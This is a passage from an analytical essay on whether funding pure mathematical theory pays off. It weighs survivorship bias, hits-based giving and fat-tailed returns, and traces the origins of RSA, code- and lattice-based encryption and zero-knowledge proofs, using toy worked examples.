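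Suppose instead that the funder draws 20 programmes at random, follows up every one and finds that exactly three paid off. There are 1,140 ways to choose three programmes from 20. If the true rate is 5%, the chance of this result is 1,140 × 0.05<sup>3</sup> × 0.95<sup>17</sup>, or about 6.0%. If it is 0.5%, the chance is 1,140 × 0.005<sup>3</sup> × 0.995<sup>17</sup>, or about 0.013%. Each success is ten times as likely at the higher rate, so the three successes together favour that rate by a factor of 1,000. Each failure is slightly less likely at the higher rate, and the 17 failures reduce the factor to about 455. The funder should now be 99.8% sure of the higher rate.

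| What the funder learns | Chance if 0.5% pay off | Chance if 5% pay off | Odds favouring 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An advocate can name 3 successes out of 1,000 | 88% | nearly 100% | 1.14 to 1 |
| An advocate can name 10 successes out of 1,000 | 3.1% | nearly 100% | 32 to 1 |
| Exactly 3 successes in 20 chosen at random | 0.013% | 6.0% | 455 to 1 |

The middle row supports the advocates. At a rate of 0.5%, 1,000 programmes yield five successes on average, so a list of ten is real evidence even if the advocate picked every item on it. But this calculation assumes 1,000 programmes. If there were 10,000, the same rate would produce about 50 successes, and a list of ten would again be almost no evidence. Advocates who rely on the length of their lists therefore have to say how many programmes they were choosing from.

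The calculation assumes that programmes are well-defined units and that each one either paid off or didn't. Real cases are less clear-cut, so the exact odds shouldn't be taken seriously outside the example. But the gap between 1.14 and 455 is so wide that the contrast would hold even if these assumptions were quite inaccurate.

### Learning from survivors

Researchers who study business ran into the same problem. Companies learn by watching other companies, but they can watch only the survivors, and the business press concentrates on the most successful of these. Denrell (2003) argued in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* that risky practices will therefore seem to improve performance even if they make no difference to it across all companies, including those that failed.

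Suppose that 100 cautious firms each earn 5% a year. Another 100 firms take large gambles, and half of them earn 25% while the other half lose 15%, so their average is also 5%. If the firms that lost money close, an observer will find only cautious firms earning 5% and gambling firms earning 25%, and will conclude that large gambles raise average returns.

Denrell's result covers more than gambling. He argued that among survivors, uninformed practices will look better than informed ones, and concentrating resources will look better than spreading them. Funding pure theory without trying to guess its use is an uninformed practice in much this sense. It can produce an occasional major success and many failures that hardly anyone hears about, so it would look like a good policy in the history books whether or not it was.

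Denrell told his students that all successful executives brush their teeth, a cruder illustration that Krakovsky (2004) reported for Stanford's business school. In Christiano's thread, rohern argued, much like Flexner, that the most successful scientists were motivated by curiosity, playfulness and perhaps a little ambition. That argument is open to the same objection. A commenter on Christiano's follow-up post, *Are Interesting Problems Useful?* (2011), pointed out that if researchers tend to work on whatever interests them, interested people will have done most of the useful research and plenty of useless research too.

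Better records would not remove the bias entirely. Krakovsky also reported Denrell's view that people describe the same behaviour differently once they know how it turned out, calling a decision visionary if it worked and reckless if it did not. Hamilton looked like a great mathematician obsessed with quaternions until programmers adopted them, and then the same work looked far-sighted. In *Good Night, and Good Luck*, a review of how management scholars treat luck, Liu and De Rond (2016) add that people readily blame bad luck for failures but are slower to credit good luck for successes. A defender of theory makes the same mistake by calling an unused result unlucky, or "not-yet-applied", and a used one a vindication.

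Denrell studied companies, and his paper does not measure how strong the bias is in the history of mathematics. According to Krakovsky, he conceded that accepting his ideas is not enough to reveal what really causes success.

### The critics' own selection

Critics sometimes overstate what this selection shows. The odds of 1.14 to 1 give almost as little support for a low base rate as for a high one, so a funder who thought that one programme in 20 proves useful should barely change that estimate on learning that advocates choose their examples.

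Christiano's evidence is also selected. He used backward tracing, starting with mathematics that had become important and then asking what its creators had been trying to do. Even if every important field had begun with a practical problem, a funder would still not know how often work on practical problems leads to an important field. Many theories built to meet a practical need have surely come to nothing, and none of them is on his list. Flexner made the same error in support of the opposite conclusion when he argued from the motives of great discoverers.

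Christiano also wrote that he could list many mathematical fields with no connection to reality and could not think of a significant contribution from any of them. This argument relies on recall, which the thread showed to be unreliable. He had listed group theory as a field with a visible use until komponisto reminded him of its origins, and Knight then pointed out uses he had overlooked.

Christiano also did not show that waiting until a theory is needed works. He would have to count the cases in which people asked for a theory and mathematicians promptly supplied it, as well as the cases in which they failed to. Engineers needed a complete theory of turbulence throughout the twentieth century and did not get one. Earlier pure research might not have helped them, but the example shows that a pressing need does not guarantee a prompt theory.

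Komponisto had argued that researchers' sense of what is interesting predicts future usefulness better than any deliberate attempt at prediction. In *Are Interesting Problems Useful?*, Christiano replied that if this is true, it is a reason to study interest as a predictor, not to leave everything as it is. A problem may interest one specialist, mathematicians in general, or engineers, and some of these groups may have better instincts than others. He suggested testing this by searching the historical record for patterns and, where the record is too thin, noting from now on who found each problem interesting and why they worked on it.

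One commenter objected that any measure used to hand out money would attract very clever people trying to cheat it. Another suggested judging research a century later, which would make cheating harder but would not help a funder today. Christiano answered that he only wanted to persuade a few altruistic researchers to think harder about how they spent their time, not to reform institutions.

The records he wanted would allow a forward study, which picks research before its outcome is known and then counts how much of it finds a use. Records begun in 2011 would now cover fifteen years. That is long enough to learn something about theory meant to solve a current problem, but too short to judge work like Galois's finite number systems, which were first used in codes 130 years later.

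## The case that a few large successes pay for many failures

Some funders accept that advocates choose their examples but do not think it matters much. The best-known defence of this view is *Hits-based giving* (Karnofsky, 2016), by a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky suspected that much of the best philanthropy is a "hits business", in which a few enormous successes do most of the good and make up for the many failures. He wrote that Open Philanthropy was open to supporting work "more than 90% likely to fail", provided its expected value (the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability) was high enough.

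A few large successes can make up for many failures if *p* × *V* > *C*, meaning that the probability of success times its value exceeds the cost. A funder who cannot tell in advance which theoretical work will succeed faces the same condition. Karnofsky compared two $1 million grants, one certain to prevent 500 premature deaths and the other with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. He regarded them as equally promising, since 10% of 5,000 is 500.

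His comparison is a stricter test than the formula. If the risky grant had only a 2% chance of success, it would prevent 100 deaths on average, at $10,000 each. Most people would say that is worth the money, but the safe grant would do five times as much good. So a defender of theory has to show not only that funding theory has a positive return, but that it does more good than the funder's best alternative.

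Karnofsky also thinks some high-risk projects are much more promising than others, and he looks for important problems that other funders neglect and that someone could plausibly solve. He asks, among other things, how much good a project would do if it fully achieved its long-term goals. A funder can ask this about use-inspired theory, but the question had no answer for number theory in 1940, because number theorists had no practical goal. His argument therefore suits ambitious work on a known problem better than the pure theory that Flexner defended. It relies on some skill at choosing projects, though he admits that hits are probably hard to predict.

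### How unevenly inventions pay

There is good evidence that a small share of inventions earns most of the money. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, examined eight data sets on inventions and innovations from companies and universities. The top tenth of each sample earned between 48% and 93% of total returns. They concluded that evaluators should not mark down a technology programme for its many economic failures, but should concentrate on its few big successes.

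Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, break the figures down:

| Sample | Number of cases | Share of value held by the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| German patents | 772 | 88% |
| German patents on US inventions | 222 | 81–85% |
| Patents licensed by Harvard | 118 | 84% |
| Patents licensed by six US universities | 350–466 a year | 91.5–93% |
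| Start-ups backed by venture capital, two samples | 383 and 670 | 62% and 59% |
| High-technology companies after joining the stock market | 110 | 62% |
| New drugs of the 1970s and early 1980s | 98 and 66 | 55% and 48% |

In the first sample, the average patent in the top tenth was worth about 66 times the average of the rest. Value was less concentrated among drugs, perhaps because several patents often protect one drug.

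Many of these samples consist of survivors. The holders of the German patents had paid renewal fees for the full term, DM 16,075 in all, so the sample leaves out every patent whose owner let it lapse. The university samples cover only patents that somebody licensed, and the drug samples only drugs that reached the market. Adding the missing failures would lower the average value but make the distribution more uneven. If one worthless patent were added for each of the 772 German patents, the top tenth of the enlarged group would be the top fifth of the original one, which must hold more than 88% of the value. On this point survivorship bias works against Karnofsky, because it hides some of the unevenness he relies on.

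### Whether science raises the stakes

None of these samples separates inventions that drew on science from those that did not. *Standing on the shoulders of science* (Watzinger, Krieger and Schnitzer, 2019) makes that comparison for about 1.1 million US patents. It counts a patent as one step from science if it cited a scientific paper, two steps if it cited a patent that did, and so on. It estimates each patent's value from how the owner's share price moved when the patent office granted it. Patents one step from science were worth 26% more on average than patents four steps away in the same technology and year.

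They also reported that patents closer to science were more likely to be among both the most valuable and the least valuable, as one would expect if science led to more big successes and more failures. But their detailed results for the extremes support only the finding about the most valuable patents. Allowing for technology and year, patents that cited science directly were 1.3 percentage points more likely than those four steps away to be in the top 5% by value, and 0.6 points less likely to be in the bottom 5%.

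In the journal version, Krieger, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2024) no longer list the two tails among their main findings. They put the advantage of citing science at 5.0% to 18.3% when comparing patents within the same firm, and at 4.0% to 42.3% across firms.

The study's method may hide extremes. When a firm receives several patents on one day, the method divides the gain in its share price equally among them, so a breakthrough and a dud granted together both appear to have middling value. About 82% of the patents that cited science were granted on the same day as others from the same firm that did not. The study also leaves out research that never led to a patent, which would include most failed theory. It is decent evidence that science helps produce valuable inventions, but weak evidence about how often scientific research fails.

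### What survives of the survivorship objection

Because payoffs are uneven, a funder could gain more than it spends even if most of its projects fail. This doesn't mean any particular funder does, because we can learn almost nothing from a known success about how often successes occur.

Famous successes can also lead a funder to overestimate *V*, the average value of a success. Suppose 100 programmes cost £1 million each. Ninety achieve nothing, nine are worth £2 million each and one is worth £200 million. The portfolio returns £218 million, a little over twice its cost. An advocate who multiplies the one-in-ten success rate by £200 million will expect a return of 20 times the cost, about nine times the true figure. Anyone who uses the value of RSA in this calculation should multiply it by the chance of another success that large, which is much smaller than the chance of finding some use.

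Even a portfolio with very large successes can do little better than an ordinary investment. Scherer and colleagues calculated what $1,000 invested in each of 110 high-technology companies would have been worth by the end of 1995. Venture capitalists had backed all of the companies, which joined the US stock market between 1983 and 1986. The stake in the software company Adobe was worth $77,565, while 35 of the companies had dropped off the exchange, many of them through bankruptcy. The successes paid for the failures, but the whole portfolio was worth $534,580, only 6.5% more than the $501,908 that the same money would have grown to in the NASDAQ index, which tracks the wider market for such shares.

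### Why an honest average can still mislead

Averaging over failures as well as successes corrects for survivorship bias. But when a few successes account for most of the benefit, the average is unreliable unless the sample is huge.

In the stock-market sample, whether venture-backed companies looked like a good investment depended on a handful of companies. The researchers' initial search missed Microsoft, which belonged in the sample and would have turned a $1,000 investment into $129,958. Adding Microsoft to the other 110 companies raises the portfolio's lead over the index from 6.5% to 31%. Leaving out three of the original companies, Adobe, Concord Computing and the biotechnology firm Amgen, puts the portfolio a third behind the index.

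The problem is worse when successes are rarer. Suppose again that one programme in 1,000 succeeds and is worth 5,000 times its cost, so the overall return is fivefold. A researcher picks 100 programmes at random and follows up every one. There is a 90% chance that none of them succeeded, in which case the measured return is zero. Otherwise, the measured return is at least 50 times the cost. No possible result is close to the true figure of five. Even a sample of 10,000 programmes, with about ten successes, could easily be wrong by a third.

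Small samples can mislead both sides of the argument. A sceptic who followed up 100 theoretical programmes and found nothing useful would have weak evidence against theory, because the same result would turn up nine times in ten even if theory were returning five times its cost. An advocate whose sample happened to include one success would overestimate the return at least tenfold.

Economists have described how uneven the payoffs are with the Pareto distribution, in which the number of inventions worth at least *V* is proportional to 1/*V*<sup>a</sup>, where *a* measures how quickly large values become rare. If *a* is 1, half as many inventions are worth at least £2 million as are worth at least £1 million. If *a* is 1 or less, large values become rare so slowly that the average never settles, however many cases anyone collects, because a case large enough to change it eventually turns up.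 Scherer and colleagues estimated *a* for roughly the most valuable quarter of each sample and got a figure below 1 in every sample except the drugs.

They did not conclude that the Pareto formula fits the whole range of inventions. An earlier paper, *The Size Distribution of Profits from Innovation* (Scherer, 1996), found that profits were closer to a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. The average of such a distribution settles eventually, and the true average must be finite because no invention can be worth more than the whole economy. But this does little to help a funder with a few dozen cases. According to *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), 92% of observations fall below the true average in some distributions of this general kind, so a small sample will usually make the average look too low. *How Much Data Do You Need?* (2018)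 considers the "80/20" rule, in which a fifth of the cases hold four-fifths of the value. It calculates that getting an average as dependable as one from a bell curve takes over a billion more observations.

Sornette and Zajdenweber applied this reasoning to science in *Economic returns of research*. They concluded that any estimate of the economic impact of science that covers only a few major discoveries is bound to be "highly unreliable". Scherer and Harhoff added that even a large number of projects would not remove much of the risk.

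A funder who follows Karnofsky's policy will therefore find it hard to tell from experience whether it is working. If every grant has a 10% chance of success, 20 grants in a row will all fail about 12% of the time. The success rate is easier to estimate than the average payoff, since a funder can count hits without working out how much each is worth. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, a member of an online forum on effective giving proposed a study along these lines and offered $1,500 to get it done.

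### Karnofsky's own list of hits

As examples of large successes, Karnofsky cited the Rockefeller Foundation's support for research on crop yields, which helped to start the Green Revolution in farming in poor countries; Katharine McCormick, the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill; and the conservative donors who paid for a long campaign to change American legal thinking. He argued that a portfolio containing one such project and many similar projects that failed would probably have performed very well.

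The Green Revolution makes this case easy to believe. Karnofsky quotes an estimate that it saved more than a billion people from starvation. At the rate in his example, 500 deaths prevented per $1 million, a success of that size would offset two million failed $1 million grants. If only 1% of those lives depended on the foundation's money, it would still offset 20,000.

These examples are also a selected list. In a footnote, Karnofsky conceded "some possibility of survivorship bias" and asked how many projects had failed for each success. He answered that he had not drawn the examples from a huge range of possibilities, because each donor would probably have appeared, before making the gift, on a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists interested in that issue.

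The list for each issue may be short, but Karnofsky chose the issues knowing that philanthropy had succeeded there, which weakens this reply. If he could have chosen from 200 issues, with ten prominent donors each and ten large gambles per donor, he was choosing from 20,000 gambles. He also picked the cases for the size of their effects, whether or not the effects were good, and people disagree sharply about whether the conservative legal movement did good. A funder applying the formula has to subtract the harm that a successful project might do, and Karnofsky recommends considering the worst plausible case as well as the best.

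All three of his examples also had a practical goal from the beginning, so none is a precedent for pure theory. The Rockefeller Foundation wanted to grow more food, McCormick wanted a contraceptive, and the conservative donors wanted to change the law.

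## Whether RSA and zero-knowledge proofs came from pure theory

RSA and zero-knowledge proofs support Flexner's position better than Karnofsky's examples do only if theorists worked on them before anyone had a use in mind. That is true of only some parts of each.

In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), the Princeton political scientist Donald Stokes classified research by whether the researcher seeks fundamental understanding and whether the researcher has a use in mind. He objected to placing all research on a single line from basic to applied, because this implies that work cannot be both. Niels Bohr wanted only understanding when he worked on the structure of the atom, and Thomas Edison wanted only a use when he worked on electric lighting. Louis Pasteur wanted both, because he was trying to find out what microbes do and to stop them from spoiling wine and beer. Stokes called Pasteur's kind of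 work use-inspired basic research, and use-inspired theory is the theoretical form of it.

### RSA by hand

The mathematics of RSA is simple enough to do with a pencil. Take the primes 5 and 11. Their product, 55, is the modulus, so everyone divides each result by 55 and keeps only the remainder. The public key is 55 and the exponent 3, and the private key is the exponent 27. To send the message 2, the sender raises it to the power 3 and gets 8. The recipient raises 8 to the power 27, keeps the remainder, and gets 2 back.

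This works because of Euler's theorem. Let φ(*n*) be the number of whole numbers below *n* that share no factor with *n* except 1. If a message *M* also shares no factor with *n* except 1, then *M*<sup>φ(*n*)</sup> leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*. When *n* is the product of two primes, subtracting one from each prime and multiplying the results gives φ(*n*), which here is 4 × 10 = 40. So 2<sup>40</sup> leaves a remainder of 1. The recipient's calculation, 8<sup>27</sup>, equals 2<sup>81</sup>, or 2<sup>40</sup> × 2<sup>40</sup> × 2, which leaves a remainder of 1 × 1 × 2 = 2. The exponents 3 and 27 undo each other because their product, 81, is one more than a multiple of 40.

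An eavesdropper who splits 55 into 5 and 11 can work out the 40 and then the 27. With a modulus hundreds of digits long, nobody has published a practical way to do this on an ordinary computer. The toy key is also insecure because 2<sup>3</sup> is smaller than 55, so an eavesdropper can recover the 2 by taking the cube root of 8. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems*, told users to throw away keys with a public exponent this small.

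A working system needs slightly more mathematics than the toy example, but RSA would still have been possible if funding for number theory had stopped in 1900. Rivest and colleagues used Euclid's algorithm, which is over 2,000 years old, to calculate one exponent from the other. They used the prime number theorem, which dates from 1896, to estimate that a user would have to test about 115 random 100-digit odd numbers to find a prime. The test they recommended was new in 1977, but it relied on number theory from before 1840. They cited an introductory textbook for both Euler's theorem and the prime number theorem.

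Number theorists' failures also supported the case for RSA. Rivest and colleagues could not prove that RSA was secure, and wrote that the only test of an encryption scheme was whether anyone could think of a way to break it. They argued that RSA was already partly "certified", because famous mathematicians had failed for three hundred years to find a fast way to factor large numbers. This evidence is weaker than the provable guarantees that some people now hope to borrow from cryptography.

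Newer number theory has mostly helped attackers. Rivest and colleagues recommended a 200-digit modulus and estimated that factoring it with the best method they knew would take 3.8 billion years at a million steps a second. Researchers in Germany factored a 200-digit RSA challenge number in 2005 using the number field sieve. This method is built on nineteenth-century algebraic number theory, which mathematicians had developed partly to study equations in whole numbers. It was a surprising use of pure theory, but it meant that RSA's users needed longer keys.

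### The problem came first

Popular versions of the story, such as *Your number's up* (2013), go straight from Hardy calling number theory useless in 1940 to the invention of RSA in 1977, leaving out the people who stated the problem that RSA solved.

The first people to work out public-key encryption were at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. One of them, Ellis, recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that in the 1960s the armed forces struggled to manage the vast number of secret keys they needed. Everyone, himself included, thought it obvious that two people could not communicate securely without first sharing a secret. He changed his mind after reading a wartime report from Bell Telephone, whose unknown author proposed that the person receiving a call should add noise to the line and then subtract it. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise. The two people needed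 no shared secret because the receiver took part in the encryption.

Ellis wondered whether written messages could work the same way, and one night in bed he proved that in principle they could. His proof, which he wrote up in 1970, used three enormous look-up tables that anyone could see. The recipient picks a random number, looks it up in the first table and sends the result to the sender. The sender uses the second table to combine that result with the message, and sends back the output. The recipient then uses the third table and the original random number to recover the message. If the tables are large and random enough, an eavesdropper cannot work backwards. The proof contains no number theory, but nobody could build such tables.

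Ellis left finding a practical version to others, because of what he called "the weakness of my number theory". Clifford Cocks, who had just abandoned a doctorate in the subject, joined GCHQ in 1973. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he said that his mentor described the problem to him one afternoon in very mathematical terms. He needed an operation that was easy to do and hard to undo, and he thought of multiplying primes because he had been working in number theory. He worked out the outline of a method overnight. Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, described what is essentially RSA, with the modulus itself as the public exponent. His version does not allow one prime to divide the other minus one, so the toy primes 5 and 11 would not work, because 5 divides 10. GCHQ decided that the method was too expensive to use, and kept it secret until 1997.

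Meanwhile, researchers outside government had come to the same problem through business. *New Directions in Cryptography* (Diffie and Hellman, 1976) began with cash dispensers, computer terminals and the prospect of companies dealing with each other over networks. Two firms with no previous contact could not be expected to wait for a courier to deliver a key. A network of *n* users also has (*n*<sup>2</sup> − *n*)/2 pairs who may want to talk privately, or almost half a million for 1,000 users.

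Diffie and Hellman solved part of the problem by showing how two strangers could agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could tap. Public-key encryption was a more ambitious goal. They set out the properties such a system must have, but described the problem of building one as "still largely open". Rivest and colleagues wrote that Diffie and Hellman's article had motivated their research. Their own paper reached the journal on 4 April 1977, about five months after that article came out.

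Malcolm Williamson, another mathematician at GCHQ, had found Diffie and Hellman's key exchange before they published it. So two groups independently thought of using factoring, and two independently thought of the key exchange, all within about four years. According to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, Diffie accepted GCHQ's claim to parallel invention. This suggests that once someone had stated the problem clearly, the solutions were not hard for the right people to find, which fits Christiano's policy of waiting until theory is needed.

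The GCHQ story also provides some evidence for the other side. Ellis's question went unanswered for more than three years, until Cocks, a number theorist, arrived. A country with no number theorists might have waited much longer. But Cocks needed only what a student learns early on, so the story supports teaching number theory more than it supports funding new research in it. Cocks had left his doctorate because it would have taken years of work before he could do anything useful.

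### Public-key encryption without number theory

Christiano was right that alternatives to number theory appeared at about the same time as RSA, but a system he did not mention is a better example than the lattices he had in mind.

The oldest public alternative came from Ralph Merkle, whose work Diffie and Hellman described in their 1976 paper. In his scheme, one person sends many small puzzles, each hiding a different key. The other person solves one at random and tells the sender which it was, without revealing the key inside. An eavesdropper has to solve about half of the puzzles to find the shared key. If the two users each do *n* steps of work, the eavesdropper has to do roughly *n*<sup>2</sup>. With a million steps each, at a million steps a second, the users would need one second and the eavesdropper about 12 days, which is far too weak for serious use. In Diffie and Hellman's own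 system, with a 200-bit prime, the users needed at most 400 multiplications each and the eavesdropper about 10<sup>30</sup> operations by the best method known.

Digital signatures, RSA's other use, also had an early alternative. Diffie and Hellman credited Leslie Lamport with a method that requires only a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. For each bit of a message, the signer prepares two secret numbers and publishes the function's output for both. To sign, the signer reveals one number from each pair, depending on whether the bit is 0 or 1. The signature was about 100 times as long as the message, although Diffie and Hellman described a way to shrink it for long messages. One of the signature standards that the US government issued in 2024 builds on this idea.

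Robert McEliece's 1978 encryption system is the best evidence for Christiano's view. It appeared a year after Rivest and colleagues submitted their paper, in the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *The Deep Space Network Progress Report 42-44*, which covered work on the antennas NASA uses to communicate with spacecraft. Engineers protect data sent across space with error-correcting codes, which add extra bits so that the receiver can correct any that noise has flipped. Some codes have a structure that makes correction quick. In McEliece's system, the recipient disguises such a code as a random one, for which nobody knows a quick method, and publishes the disguised version as the public key. The sender encodes a message with it and deliberately flips 50 of the 1,024 bits. Only the recipient, who knows the hidden structure, can quickly correct the errors.

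The security level of McEliece's system has been more stable than RSA's. Classic McEliece (2023), the team behind a modern version, reports that the original's security level has remained stable through dozens of attack papers over 40 years. The team is judging its own scheme, but many other cryptographers agree.

The drawback of McEliece's system is the size of its key. According to Stinson (1995), in *Cryptography*, the public key was a table of 524 by 1,024 bits, or 536,576 bits. The RSA key that Rivest and colleagues recommended was about 1,330 bits, even with a full-length exponent. At 300 bits a second, a common modem speed in 1978, the McEliece key would have taken half an hour to send and the RSA key less than five seconds.

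The case for lattices is weaker than Christiano implied. He probably had in mind an early relative, a scheme by Merkle and Hellman based on the puzzle of finding which items in a list add up to a given total. They presented it in October 1977, which is the right period, but Adi Shamir broke it in 1982, so it was no substitute for RSA. Kohnfelder's MIT undergraduate thesis, *Towards a Practical Public-key Cryptosystem* (1978), covered it alongside RSA and Merkle's puzzles as one of the options of the day. Lattice encryption with serious evidence of security came in the late 1990s, and Oded Regev put it into something like its modern form in 2005.

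Anyone can find a list of secret numbers from enough exact equations such as 3*a* + 5*b* = 31. If each answer has a small random error and the list is several hundred numbers long, nobody knows an efficient way to find the secret numbers. The public key in Regev's scheme is a set of these slightly wrong equations. ML-KEM, a standard built on this approach, now protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the network company Cloudflare, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026).

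Christiano's alternatives still depend on pure mathematics. McEliece's codes rely on Galois's finite number systems, and Hermann Minkowski did much to develop the theory of lattices in the 1890s to solve problems in number theory. The alternatives show that public-key encryption did not need prime numbers, but the credit for them goes to other theorists, most of whom had no use in mind either.

### How much the delay would have cost

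The counterfactual benefit of number theory is what the world would have lost by relying on these alternatives. Before the 1990s the loss would probably have been small, because few people outside governments and banks used encryption, and banks could distribute keys through trusted central computers. Public-key encryption came into wide use around 1995, when people began to buy things on the web.

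By then a fast home modem could receive 28,800 bits a second, so a McEliece key would have taken about 19 seconds to arrive each time a customer visited a new shop. That would have been irritating, but people already waited nearly as long for pictures, and browser makers could have built in the keys of popular shops. Lattice systems with much smaller keys were a year or two away. Without number theory, secure shopping would probably have been clumsier for several years and might have started a few years late.

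Without RSA, more cryptographers would have worked on codes and lattices in the 1980s, and good versions might have arrived sooner. But RSA's success attracted many of the people who later developed lattice systems, and without it the field might have stayed small. Either way, the counterfactual gain is closer to a few years of RSA's benefits than to the half-century that advocates tend to credit it with.

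Elliptic curves are a better example for advocates of pure theory, because mathematicians studied them for centuries for their own sake. Neal Koblitz and Victor Miller independently proposed using them for encryption in 1985. Their systems need far shorter keys than RSA, and browsers that use ML-KEM usually pair it with an elliptic-curve method in case one of the two fails. Cryptographers choose safe curves with the help of a theorem that Helmut Hasse proved in the 1930s. That theorem, proved in Hardy's lifetime, fits the story of "useless" number theory finding a use much better than Euler's does. A funder who had given up on number theory in 1900 would have lost elliptic-curve encryption, or got it later.

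### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said the weaknesses do not affect the new US standards designed to withstand quantum computers, which include ML-KEM. The Financial Times had already reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, the version of RSA used in online finance, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026).

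The announcement does not undo RSA's success in protecting customers since the 1990s, unless someone found the weaknesses long ago and used them secretly, which is unlikely. The announcement may shorten the time RSA has left. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than before. But cryptographers were already planning to retire RSA, because Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could factor large numbers quickly. In July, Willison (2026) quoted a comment that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, since the move away from RSA and elliptic curves was already under way.

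The news also shows the limits of the "certification" Rivest and colleagues relied on, because a record of failed attacks covers only the attackers who have tried so far.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

The modulus 55 also works for a zero-knowledge proof. Suppose a prover wants to convince a checker that she knows a square root of 34, meaning a number whose square leaves a remainder of 34 when divided by 55. Her secret is 12, whose square, 144, leaves that remainder.

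1. She picks a random number, say 7, and sends the checker its square, 49.
2. The checker flips a coin.
3. If it lands heads, she reveals the 7, and the checker confirms that its square is 49. If it lands tails, she multiplies the 7 by her secret and sends the remainder of 84, which is 29. The checker confirms that 29<sup>2</sup> and 49 × 34 leave the same remainder, 16.

Someone who doesn't know the secret can prepare for heads or tails but not both, so she fails each round half the time. Her chance of surviving 20 rounds is less than one in a million. The checker learns nothing about the secret number, 12, because he could have written a convincing record of the whole conversation himself by choosing the final answers first and working out opening numbers to match. Anyone can find the secret by trial and error with a modulus of 55, but finding it is as hard as factoring when the modulus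 is hundreds of digits long.

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs in 1985. Their main contribution was the definition: a proof reveals nothing if the checker could have simulated the conversation alone. Their purpose is less clear. They presented the work as a theory of how much knowledge a proof has to convey, which sounds like pure theory, but Goldwasser and Micali had recently been designing protocols for people who distrust each other, including one for playing poker without a dealer or physical cards. Players in such a game need to show that they have followed the rules without showing their hands. So the researchers had a use in mind, although no business was asking for it.

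The practical applications came in stages. In 1986, Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson showed that any statement with an efficiently checkable proof also has a zero-knowledge proof, if secure encryption exists. The same year, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir replaced the checker's coin flips with the output of a scrambling function, so that a prover could produce the entire proof alone and send it in one message. They wanted a practical way for a person or a smart card to prove its identity. In 1989, Claus Schnorr used their approach to design a short and fast digital signature.

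These early proofs grew with the size of the statement, so a proof about a long computation would be very long. Complexity theorists had discovered that anyone can rewrite a proof so that a checker will almost certainly notice an error after reading only a few randomly chosen places in it. Joe Kilian used this result in 1992 to avoid the long proofs, and Micali removed the need for interaction two years later. Their methods were much too slow to run on a real computer.

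Between 2010 and 2013 several groups, including Jens Groth's, found methods for zero-knowledge proofs that were fast enough for practical use. These methods translate a claim about a computation into a claim that two polynomials are equal. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points, so if the checker compares them at a single secret point chosen from about 10<sup>76</sup> possibilities, a false claim has almost no chance of passing. The methods use pairings to make the comparison without revealing the point. Pairings are operations on elliptic curves, and they developed from one that André Weil introduced in 1940, the year of Hardy's forecast.

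The cryptocurrency Zcash launched in 2016 with proofs of about 300 bytes. Since then, companies have used succinct proofs to check large batches of Ethereum transactions, so that each computer on the network need not repeat the work. In 2025, Google added zero-knowledge age checks to its digital wallet so that users could prove they are old enough without giving a date of birth. European Union countries are due to offer citizens digital identity wallets by the end of 2026, and the legislation encourages but does not require zero-knowledge proofs.

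Most of these uses have an alternative that doesn't need zero-knowledge proofs. Some Ethereum systems accept transactions at once and allow about a week for anyone to challenge them. For age checks, a government office could sign a batch of single-use tokens saying "over 18", using the method David Chaum showed in 1982 for signing something without seeing it. These alternatives are slower or less private, so zero-knowledge proofs add some value over them, but much less than the total value of the systems that use the proofs.

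The largest use of zero-knowledge proofs may be in digital signatures, a use people rarely count. Fiat and Shamir's method of turning an interactive proof into a single message underlies several signature schemes, including ML-DSA, the main US signature standard designed to resist quantum computers. People now replacing RSA signatures are likely to adopt a scheme that began as a zero-knowledge proof. Lamport's method produces signatures without this work, but they are far longer.

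### Which parts were pure

The table sorts the main steps by Stokes's two questions.

| Step | Date | What the researchers were after | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's and Euler's theorems | 1640–1763 | Patterns in whole numbers | Pure theory |
| Hasse's theorem and Weil's pairing | 1930s–1940 | The structure of curves | Pure theory |
| Ellis's existence proof | 1970 | Fewer secret keys for the armed forces | Use-inspired theory |
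| Cocks's system and RSA | 1973, 1977 | A working version of public-key encryption | Mostly applied |
| Diffie and Hellman's paper | 1976 | Private business over computer networks | Use-inspired theory |
| Definition of zero-knowledge proofs | 1985 | What a proof reveals, and protocols between people who distrust each other | Use-inspired theory, close to pure |
| Fiat and Shamir's and Schnorr's schemes | 1986, 1989 | Identification and signatures | Mostly applied |
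| Proofs that a checker can test in a few places | 1990–1992 | The limits of efficient checking | Pure theory |
| Fast succinct proofs | 2010–2016 | Outsourced computing and private payments | Mostly applied |

The pure theory behind RSA was old, elementary and already in textbooks. Everything new in RSA was a response to a problem that Ellis, and then Diffie and Hellman, had stated. Zero-knowledge proofs drew on a larger and more recent body of pure theory, including some deep mathematics. Weil's pairing is a better example than RSA or zero-knowledge proofs of theory that was developed with no use in mind and later became useful.

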